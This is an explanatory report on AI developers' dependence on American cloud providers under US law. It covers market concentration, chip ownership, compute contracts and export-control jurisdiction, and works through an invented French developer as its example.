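# Dependence of AI developers on cloud providers under one country's law

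## Why AI developers rent computing power, and the argument about dependence

Most companies that develop AI models rent the computers that run them from cloud companies, which operate data centers around the world and sell access to them over the internet. The three biggest, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are American. The argument about dependence is that if American law binds these companies, the American government can cut off a developer's access in Paris or Seoul, and the developer may have no other provider to turn to.

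Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, applies the argument about dependence to banks and governments as well as AI. In *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* (2026), she quotes a European minister who had long known that reliance on American companies was a risk, and who added, "We never thought the United States would be a threat." Whether AI developers should share that worry depends partly on the law and partly on facts about computing hardware.

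### Accelerators, data centres and clouds

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly a few simple operations repeated an enormous number of times on long lists of numbers. Nvidia makes the most familiar kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is no longer the newest GPU, but developers still train and run models on it.

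Accelerators are installed in servers, which are mounted in racks in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. A data centre's size is usually measured by the power it draws. A traditional one draws 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), while a large AI data centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 households use.

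A hyperscaler is a cloud company that runs very large data centres in many countries. The chief examples are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. As Asad Ramzanali points out in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), all three also design chips and offer their own AI models, so a developer that rents from them is renting from a competitor. A developer would have this commercial worry even if no government ever gave a cloud company an order.

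Hyperscalers group their data centres into cloud regions, each covering one area, such as Frankfurt or northern Virginia, and customers choose the region where their work will run. Google Cloud divides each region further into zones with fast connections between them, and advises customers to spread important applications over several zones and regions. Customers have fewer options for AI work, because many regions lack the right chips. Google Cloud offers H100 machines in only one of its three Frankfurt zones, has only smaller GPUs in Milan and Berlin, and lists no GPU locations in France.

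The customer rents infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is bare computing power, by the hour or under contract. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US government's standards institute, gives the standard definition. Under IaaS, the customer can run any software it likes and controls the operating systems, storage and applications, but it does not manage or control the underlying infrastructure. A developer can therefore own all of its code and model weights while another company decides whether the machines stay on.

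The cost and security of access also depend on the contract. ITPro's *GPU-as-a-service* (2026) describes three common ways to pay. On-demand rental is flexible but expensive. Reserved capacity is cheaper, but the customer pays for the whole term whether or not it uses the machines. Spot rental gives access to a provider's spare machines at a discount of up to 70%, but the provider can take them back with or without notice.

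### Training and inference

Developers use rented accelerators for two jobs, and an interruption does very different damage to each.

Training is the long computation that produces a model. At the largest scale it runs for weeks or months on tens of thousands of GPUs, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of such runs. The GPUs work in lockstep, so one failure can halt the whole job. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, puts the typical time between failures for one GPU at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years. With tens of thousands of GPUs, it estimates a 91% chance of a breakdown within three hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 2,000 would lose one roughly every two days.

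Engineers deal with failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model and whatever else the software needs to resume. After a failure, the job restarts from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saved checkpoints in under ten seconds on models of up to 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). *All is Not Lost* (2025) recounts that some teams train on spot machines, which the provider may reclaim, because the rent is lower and checkpoints make the interruptions bearable.

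So training tolerates interruption rather well as long as the storage that holds the checkpoints remains reachable, a condition *All is Not Lost* also mentions. Ordinary hardware failures rarely cut off access to that storage, but closing a customer's account could, if the only copies of the checkpoints are in the same account as the machines.

Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Each request is short, but they arrive at all hours, and a checkpoint does not help a user who is waiting for an answer. The nearest comparison is an ordinary cloud outage. In October 2025 a fault at one Amazon data centre in northern Virginia disrupted British banking services and grounded flights at two American airlines, as Duffy recounts. Amazon fixed it quickly. A live AI service that lost its machines for two weeks would be worse off than a training run that lost two weeks, since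 its users could go elsewhere in the meantime. Many customer contracts at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, allow customers to leave with little or no notice, according to Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Inference also accounts for the smaller share of computing costs, at least for a leading developer. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of that went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on research and development, which includes training. A developer that wanted to prepare for losing its cloud provider could therefore start by securing backup computing for its live service, at a fraction of the cost of duplicating everything.

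### Why developers do not simply buy

AI developers rent computing power partly because owning it takes a lot of capital. Mistral, a French developer that chose to own its hardware, borrowed $830 million from seven banks for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs at a data centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, according to the lenders' law firm, Linklaters. That is about $60,000 of debt per GPU. The full cost is probably higher, since Mistral's lawyers at Gide describe the loan as a contribution to buying the GPUs and developing the site.

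Renting computing power spreads its cost over time, so a developer does not need a large loan before it starts. In October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual deals with neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in accelerators), while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates, running 2,000 H100s all year would cost between $48 million and $62 million.

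Chips are also scarce. Rents for Nvidia's H100 rose about 22% within a month, to $3.28 an hour in early September, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* (Jeong, 2026). Rents for a four-year-old chip would normally fall, and the report attributes the rise to companies that could not get enough of the newer chips. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, among the bottlenecks that hold up new data centres.

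A developer with money and chips still needs enough electricity to run them. The newest racks can draw up to 150 kilowatts, while companies usually build their server rooms for 10 to 20, an industry executive told ITPro. A new site also needs a grid connection, which takes between two and ten years in the European Union, depending on the country. In the main hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) the average is seven to ten years, according to the IEA, and Euronews (2026) reported waits of up to 13 years in the most congested places. Around Frankfurt, grid operators have already allocated every connection for the next few years, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s Data Center Boom is Pushing the Power Grid to its Limits*.

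AI developers also rent because few of them can wait for a new data centre to be built. A hyperscale data centre takes two to four years to build from scratch, according to TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* (2026), and even Microsoft and Google rent from neoclouds to get capacity sooner.

AI developers still rely heavily on renting as they grow. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had yet to begin, according to Global Data Center Hub's (2026) analysis of its stock market prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Even the data centres that Anthropic now plans to set up for itself will be leased and managed by partners. The company can limit its dependence on any single supplier because it built software that moves work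 between different chips in different clouds, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are all American, so a foreign developer that copied this strategy would still depend on companies subject to US law.

### The French developer

An invented French AI developer will be the example here. It trains its models on 2,000 Nvidia H100s, which it rents in the Frankfurt region of an American hyperscaler, and it serves its finished model to customers from the same region. Its staff are in France, the machines are in Germany, and the operator (the company that runs the data centre and provides the cloud service) is American.

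### The argument in five premises

The case that this company depends on American law needs five premises.

1. A few clouds hold most of the capacity. If the French developer wants thousands of accelerators at short notice, it can turn to only a handful of companies.
2. One state's law reaches those clouds. The American government can give binding orders to the hyperscaler about machines in Frankfurt, even though Frankfurt is in Germany.
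3. That law allows a cut-off, and the provider can carry it out. A cut-off is the suspension or refusal of a service to a customer. The government needs a legal basis for ordering one, and the hyperscaler needs the technical means, which under IaaS it normally has.
4. The state uses this power, or its use is credible. A threat that the French developer takes seriously can change its behaviour before anyone issues an order.
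5. The developer cannot replace the capacity in time.

If all five premises hold, the French developer's business continues only as long as the American government allows it. Duffy's article contains most of these steps, and its main example is Russia, where American sanctions made the hyperscalers drop their customers in 2024. The article also contains some material for a reply. Hyperscalers offer better security and maintenance than most customers could manage alone, so leaving has drawbacks. Although the companies "can’t control Washington", they have influence there and a strong interest in using it, because foreign customers who stop trusting them will take their business away. This counts against the fourth premise, though how much is hard to judge in the abstract.

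The argument is also much weaker for an American developer, which would be subject to American law even if it owned its machines or rented them from a foreign cloud provider.

The second and third premises are enough to establish exposure, which means being within reach of a state's legal power to restrict access, whether or not the state ever uses it. Dependence is exposure combined with the inability to replace what is lost in time and at bearable cost, so an exposed developer is dependent only if the fifth premise also holds. Suppose the French developer rents another eight H100s in Frankfurt for small experiments. It is exposed there too, since the same order would close that account. But the October price survey alone found 34 providers advertising H100s, so the developer should be able to replace eight quickly and with little disruption, though those providers may also be within reach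 of American law. If it lost the 2,000 GPUs and the live service running on them, and nobody else had a cluster of that size free, the company could fail.

"In time" also means something different for training than for the live service. A training run might survive a month's delay if its checkpoints are stored elsewhere, but the live service would have to be restored within hours, or perhaps days, so the fifth premise could easily be true of one and false of the other.

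A cut-off also differs from access to data, though debates about reliance on American clouds often confuse the two. In a cut-off, the hyperscaler disables the French developer's account and its users get error messages, but nobody has read its files. With access to data, an American court orders the hyperscaler to hand over records of what those users typed. The service keeps running, and the developer may not find out. The two risks need different defences. Encryption with keys that only the developer holds can keep stored records unreadable, but keeping the service running after a cut-off would take a second cluster with an independent provider. That cluster would not protect the records still stored in Frankfurt.

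## How concentrated AI computing capacity is

The most direct way to test the first premise would be to count the accelerators each provider has free to rent today in clusters big enough to train a model. Cloud companies do not publish that number, so researchers look instead at what customers pay, how much power data centres draw, which cloud regions offer accelerators, where chips go after they leave the factory, and who buys them.

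### Cloud revenue and data centre capacity

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. The total covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), platform services (ready-made environments in which customers build software) and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3*). Amazon took 26% of the total, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each.

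The three leaders together have 61% of the market, and that share has hardly changed in years. It was 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% a year after that, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Over the same three years the market grew from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion, and the three leaders took about three-fifths of the new business.

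Synergy also measures data centre capacity, by the power available to the computers inside. It tracks 21 companies that it calls hyperscale operators. This group is wider than the hyperscalers defined earlier because it includes companies such as Meta and Apple that build mainly for their own services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 57% of the group's capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that the whole group held 48% of the world's data centre capacity at the end of 2025. The three companies therefore have roughly 27% of the world total, which includes the server rooms that ordinary companies run for themselves.

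The United States had 55% of the world's hyperscale data centre capacity in the third quarter of 2025, up from 52% three years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*. Europe and China each had about 15% at the end of 2024, according to the group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*. In the August 2026 ranking, 15 of the 20 largest markets are American, and Northern Virginia and Beijing together hold 17% of the capacity. Dublin is the only European market in the top 20, which leaves out Frankfurt, where the French developer rents its GPUs.

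### Where the accelerators are

Neither of Synergy's measures isolates AI, because data centre capacity may power accelerators or ordinary services such as email. Researchers at the University of Oxford tried to isolate AI computing by looking at what cloud companies offer in each region. Their first census, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), covered six large providers. It sorted countries into those that host accelerators suitable for training, those whose accelerators are more useful for inference, and those with none.

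*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by the same three researchers, widened the census to nine providers and counted 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had accelerators. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had accelerators suitable for training. By this count, developers in most countries cannot rent an accelerator located in their own country from any of the nine providers.

The census is good evidence of where computing capacity is but weak evidence of how much there is, because it counts each region once, whether the region holds a few hundred accelerators or a hundred thousand. It also covers only what providers offer to the public, which leaves out the private clusters where the largest laboratories do much of their work.

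Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so shipments can be tracked from there. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are weaker models, partly because of export controls.

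Epoch AI keeps a list of individual AI data centres. In July 2026 it had more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, with combined computing power equal to about 12 million H100s, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Only three of the top 60 were in China. But the listed sites amount to roughly 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, and the rest might be spread quite differently. The list probably over-represents projects that their owners announce.

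### Who owns the accelerators

Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership bear most directly on the first premise. Its researchers start from the sales that chip companies report, then divide the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, because real performance depends on the task.

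Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). According to an article on longform.social, Epoch AI's figures for the others are just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

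These estimates have wide margins of error. For example, Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of its estimated 5 million H100-equivalents, but the true TPU figure could plausibly be from 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

Meta has no cloud division, so a developer cannot rent its chips. The other four companies own about 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone own about 55%. These shares overstate what the companies can rent out, because Google also uses its accelerators to train its own models, answer searches and choose advertisements. Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its accelerators between these uses and its cloud customers.

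### Why the measures disagree

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 61% of cloud revenue, 57% of hyperscale capacity and about 55% of AI computing power. Their combined share is similar across the three measures, but their individual shares vary more.

| Company | Share of cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Approximate share of AI computing power owned, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 13% |
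| Microsoft | 19% | 17% |
| Google | 16% | 25% |
| Oracle | 4% | 5% |
| Meta | not ranked | 11% |
| Chinese companies | about 10% | just over 5% |

Cloud revenue includes much ordinary computing, such as websites, databases and company accounts. Amazon has led that business for well over a decade, which helps explain why its share of revenue is twice its share of accelerators. Google has a larger share of accelerators than of revenue, partly because it keeps so many accelerators for itself.

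Revenue also goes to whoever sells a service, even if another company owns the machines. Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten in 2026 with 2% of the market, although it rents nearly all its computing power from companies in the same ranking.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Epoch AI's 5% figure covers only five chip designers, of which Huawei is the only Chinese one. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips. Smuggling may be considerable. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

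Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, 100,000 chips would be only 0.5% of the world total, too few to change the overall distribution much. The customs data, which put China's share at 10%, suggest a larger possible error in the 5% figure.

Another problem is that the ownership shares are from the end of 2025. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of AI computing power added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the shares describe a much smaller stock of chips than exists now.

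The first premise survives all this as a statement about shares. On any of these measures, three companies hold more than half of the relevant market, although the ownership figure includes chips that they do not rent out. It is less clear that the French developer has only a handful of places to go. About 24% of the world's AI computing power belongs to neither the five American giants nor Chinese companies. That is nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, and the French developer needs 2,000. Much of the 24% is not for rent, and long contracts tie up much of the rest, but it would take only a tiny fraction to replace the cluster in Frankfurt. For a developer of this size, the shortage of free accelerators is probably a bigger obstacle than the market share of the leading clouds. (Some of the smaller providers are American too, which matters for the second premise.)

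A frontier laboratory has far fewer options, because very few companies could supply computing capacity on the scale it needs. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, rents capacity in two clusters of data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That would pay for about 625,000 H100s running around the clock at October's price of $2.74 an hour each.

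### What produces the concentration

Few companies can afford to buy accelerators on this scale. Amazon's capital spending passed $77 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its cash flow (Linford, 2026, *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*). That is about $840 million a day, slightly more than Mistral borrowed for its 13,800 GPUs. Some of that spending goes to warehouses and delivery, but even a small part of it would far exceed what a new cloud company can raise.

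The largest buyers also take much of the chip supply. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. These customers also place the largest orders, so their share does not prove that Nvidia favours them. But when chips are scarce, sales to hyperscalers leave fewer accelerators for smaller clouds, which have to wait. Google and Amazon can also supply themselves with chips of their own design.

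Investment deals tie AI laboratories to particular clouds. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2026, when it agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. In return, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon would thus invest at most $33 billion in total and receive orders worth at least three times as much, though it must build and run the machines to fill them.

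Microsoft and Nvidia made a similar arrangement in November 2025. Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Google also both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, and Fortune (2026) expected Google and Amazon to be among the biggest winners from Anthropic's stock market listing. A smaller cloud with spare accelerators could match a hyperscaler's hourly price, but it could hardly invest billions of dollars too.

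These deals do not have to be exclusive, and Anthropic's are not. They make a company that already has a large share more likely to get the next large order, but they still leave the laboratory several suppliers to choose from.

### What the laboratories have signed

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because it had to publish a prospectus before its shares went on sale in November 2026. An amended version disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments falls outside that total. The prospectus also lists $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments, according to Linford's *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (2026). These categories may overlap, so adding them together could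 count some commitments twice.

For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At the third-quarter rate, $895.4 billion would last more than 20 years, so Anthropic has evidently committed to growing very fast with suppliers it has already chosen.

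Besides its deals with Amazon and Microsoft, Anthropic has an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, InterCapital reports. An earlier deal with Google's cloud covered up to a million TPUs. Outsiders can see little of the terms of the largest contracts. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Google and Amazon report their deals only as part of larger totals in their filings, while SpaceX's prospectus describes its smaller contract with Anthropic in detail. The SpaceX contract runs through May 2029, and either side can cancel it.

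An analyst told Morningstar for *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that having several suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller laboratory has. The analyst also distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has permits and power and is running. A developer that lost one cloud could not fall back on a data centre that another supplier had yet to finish.

Anthropic also had to spend $5 billion on short-term computing commitments in the third quarter, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 钛媒体. Computing and infrastructure costs equaled 58% of its revenue that quarter, up from 48% in the second.

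OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. The Oracle share includes Stargate, a programme of very large data centres built for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, or 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Amazon or Meta owned. OpenAI has considerable bargaining power as such a large customer, but it owned very little of the hardware.

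Mistral has gone further towards owning its machines. Its main documented commitment is the loan from seven banks for the GPUs near Paris, rather than a rental contract with one cloud provider. The site is small by American companies' standards. Even if each of its 13,800 GPUs were as powerful as three H100s, their total computing capacity would be less than 1% of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

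### What works against it

Neoclouds have grown quickly. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to well over $1 billion in quarterly cloud revenue in the two years to autumn 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had 2% of the much larger market that Synergy tracks, or about $3.4 billion. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that the newcomers were disrupting the market and bringing in investment. He also expects many to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge or be taken over.

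Neoclouds sometimes supply the hyperscalers instead of competing with them. Microsoft rents accelerators from neoclouds and resells the capacity to its own customers, so a developer with an Azure contract may be using a neocloud's machines. The neocloud then adds to the supply of accelerators, but the developer still depends on Microsoft for access.

AI laboratories that build their own computing capacity may do more to spread ownership. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI. The combined company now sells capacity to others and has 3% of cloud revenue, close behind Oracle. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, and OpenAI has reportedly considered investing in its own hardware.

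So far, these efforts have not reversed the trend. The three leaders' share of cloud revenue fell by about two percentage points in the year to autumn 2026, but the five American giants' share of AI computing power had risen by eight points in the two years before that. Synergy expects hyperscale operators to have 67% of all data centre capacity by 2031, up from 48% at the end of 2025, and the share in companies' own server rooms to fall from 32% to 19%.

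## Which states can reach a data centre

A legal tie is a fact that lets a state claim authority over a data centre, and one data centre can have ties to several states. The most important ties are the building's location, the operator's nationality, the origin of the chips and the customers' nationality. For example, if a French developer's accelerators are in Frankfurt, German law applies to them because of their location, and American law may apply as well.

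### Location and operator

International law lets a state regulate what people do on its territory, and some conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Under this territorial principle, Germany can inspect the Frankfurt data centre, tax it or order its operator to drop a customer. Governments that want more control over computing tend to rely on location. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites India's data centre policy and the European Commission's plan for AI, which both call for data centres at home.

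Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The French developer's hyperscaler is an American company, so the American government can give it orders about its machines in Frankfurt.

Hyperscalers often operate abroad through local companies. In May 2026, executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Google testified under oath to an inquiry by the lower house of the French parliament. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Google bills its French cloud customers through a French company in Paris, though Google's witness described the business as American by nationality and by capital. France can regulate the Paris company as a French company, but its American parent controls it, and the American government can order the parent to use that control.

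The building may belong to yet another company. Amazon told the inquiry that it ran 15 data centres in France, all in other companies' buildings. Google rents space at three sites around Paris, and Microsoft leases its French sites. The hyperscaler controls the servers and software, but the landlord controls the doors and the power supply, so the French government could stop the machines through the landlord without the hyperscaler's help.

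### The foreign direct product rule

American law can also apply to the chips themselves, even abroad. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything in the United States and every item of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover many foreign-made goods with American parts, usually when controlled parts make up more than 25% of the value, or more than 10% for goods sent to a few heavily restricted countries.

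Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it in Taiwan. To reach chips like this, BIS uses the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. There are two ways for a chip to qualify:

- The chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software. A chip designed with controlled American design software is an example.
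- The chip comes from a factory that is itself the direct product of such technology, or that has a "major component" which is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential machine may be enough.

The second route applies regardless of who designed the chip. An accelerator designed in Europe or China could fall under American rules if its manufacturer used certain kinds of American machinery.

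The chip must also be powerful enough, which BIS measures by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A data centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A TPP of 1,600 is enough if the chip also has high performance relative to its area. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, more than three times the main threshold.

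Finally, the rule depends on the destination. According to Cleary Trade Watch, an earlier version applied only to chips bound for certain groups of countries. The version in force in April 2026 applied to advanced chips going anywhere in the world, which would include the H100s in Frankfurt.

A chip can be subject to the EAR without anyone needing a licence to ship it, because licence requirements depend on separate factors such as the destination and the buyer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to three groups of countries and to five other countries. Germany and France are not among any of these, so the French developer's provider can add H100s in Frankfurt without a destination-based licence.

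That could change quickly, because BIS can notify an individual company that particular foreign-made items need a licence without first rewriting the general rule. It can do so orally, as long as a written notice follows within two working days.

The origin of the chips gives the American government less power over machines that are already running. Most export controls apply when someone ships an item, re-exports it or transfers it to a new user, so they don't apply to a chip that stays in its rack in Frankfurt. End-use controls go further by restricting what the owner may do with a chip. The November 2026 rule includes one for data centres that provide a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies.

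### The customer's nationality

France can regulate the developer because it is a French company. For example, France could forbid the developer from training a particular model, even on machines in Germany.

The United States has no such authority over a French company, but it can use customers' nationality to decide whom an American operator, or a foreign owner of controlled chips, may serve. Its authority to do this comes from the operator's nationality or the origin of the chips, and the customer's nationality only determines whom the restriction affects.

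The November 2026 rule applies to any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under an American arms embargo, and it includes China. The rule would therefore cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris. If a Chinese company bought the French developer, the restriction would apply to the developer at once, even if its staff, machines and contracts stayed the same.

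### Authority and enforcement

A state that claims authority over a data centre may not be able to control it. Richardson and colleagues explain that control also depends on the state's power to enforce its orders, whether companies cooperate, and international agreements.

German police can enter the Frankfurt data centre, but American agents cannot without Germany's consent. Accordingly, the regulations that BIS administers allow its officials to investigate abroad but require them to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible.

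If the operator of a data centre in Frankfurt is American, the American government can order its parent company to close a customer's account and can fine the company if it refuses. The company's engineers can disable the account from another continent. Legal discussions of data centres invoke nationality less often than location, but the operator's nationality may matter more when a government wants to cut off a customer.

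A foreign company that owns American-designed chips is harder for the American government to reach. If the company has no staff or property in the United States, the government may have to act through its suppliers, for instance by stopping Nvidia from selling it more chips. The machines it already has would keep running, at least until they needed parts or support that it could get only from American companies.

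Two states can also give contradictory orders. Suppose the United States told the hyperscaler to stop serving the French developer and Germany told it to continue. Under the EAR, obeying either country's rules does not excuse a company from the other's, so the hyperscaler would have to break one country's law. It would probably obey the United States, where it has its headquarters and much of its business, but a large enough European fine could change its decision.

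The president of Microsoft France told the inquiry that the company's contracts with European customers commit it to respecting European Union law in every case. She also said that Microsoft complies with the law of every state in which it operates. Microsoft could not do both if European Union law conflicted with another state's law, so the companies' promises do not settle which states can reach a data centre.

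European governments also use their own authority over the same companies, and European law, like US law, can apply to data stored abroad. Google's witness told the Assemblée nationale that the company receives nearly 15,000 requests for information a year from French authorities and answers about 80% of them. Microsoft's president in France also pointed to a 2023 European regulation on electronic evidence, which lets the authorities of one member state order a cloud provider to produce data wherever it is stored.

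### How much capacity abroad has an American operator

Richardson and colleagues, from RAND and other research organisations, tried to measure how far the nationality principle could extend American authority. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. The projects include existing and planned supercomputers and clouds, with a recorded value of $360 billion. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

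The team searched with Perplexity, an AI search tool, then checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it found. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services in it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed how many accelerators they had, so the team used reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

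| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one project in five, but these projects are unusually large and make up almost half of the total value. The Chinese figures include data centres inside China. Outside China, Chinese companies operate 6% of the projects, which account for 1% of the value.

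The team could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, about $130 billion, which is the biggest gap in the data. The American share of the total is therefore between 48%, if none of those operators is American, and 84%, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for 75% of the value. For AI projects, the range is 56% to 81%, and the American share is again about 75% where the operator is known.

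The 75% figure is the best estimate only if the unidentified operators resemble the identified ones, and they may not. The team's initial list of well-known operators had ten American companies, twelve Chinese ones and only four from other countries. A small local operator was probably easier to miss than Microsoft, which would make the true American share lower than 75%. But many planned projects had not yet announced an operator, so Richardson and colleagues think their 48% may understate the American role in existing data centres.

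Even if every unidentified operator were domestic, domestic companies would operate 47% of data centres by value, slightly less than American companies. A government that gets a data centre built on its territory therefore has a good chance of sharing authority over it with the United States.

The paper also estimates the American government's reach over the whole world's computing capacity. It takes Synergy Research Group's figure of 54% for the share located in the United States, then adds the American-operated part of the rest:

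0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

With the 56% figure for AI projects, the result is 80%. Both calculations treat the 54% as a share of all computing capacity, though Synergy's figure covers only hyperscale data centres. They also assume that American companies operate the same share of capacity in China as in other countries, which is unlikely. China has about 15% of the world's hyperscale capacity. If American companies operate none of that and 48% of the remaining 31%, the total falls from 76% to about 69%. That is still well over half, mostly because so much capacity is in the United States.

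The data are also old for such a fast-growing industry. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, most of today's AI computing power came into use after the team stopped collecting data. Some planned projects may never have opened, since 12% of all projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks. The study is good evidence that American companies operate a large part of the world's foreign data centres, but the percentages may have changed considerably.

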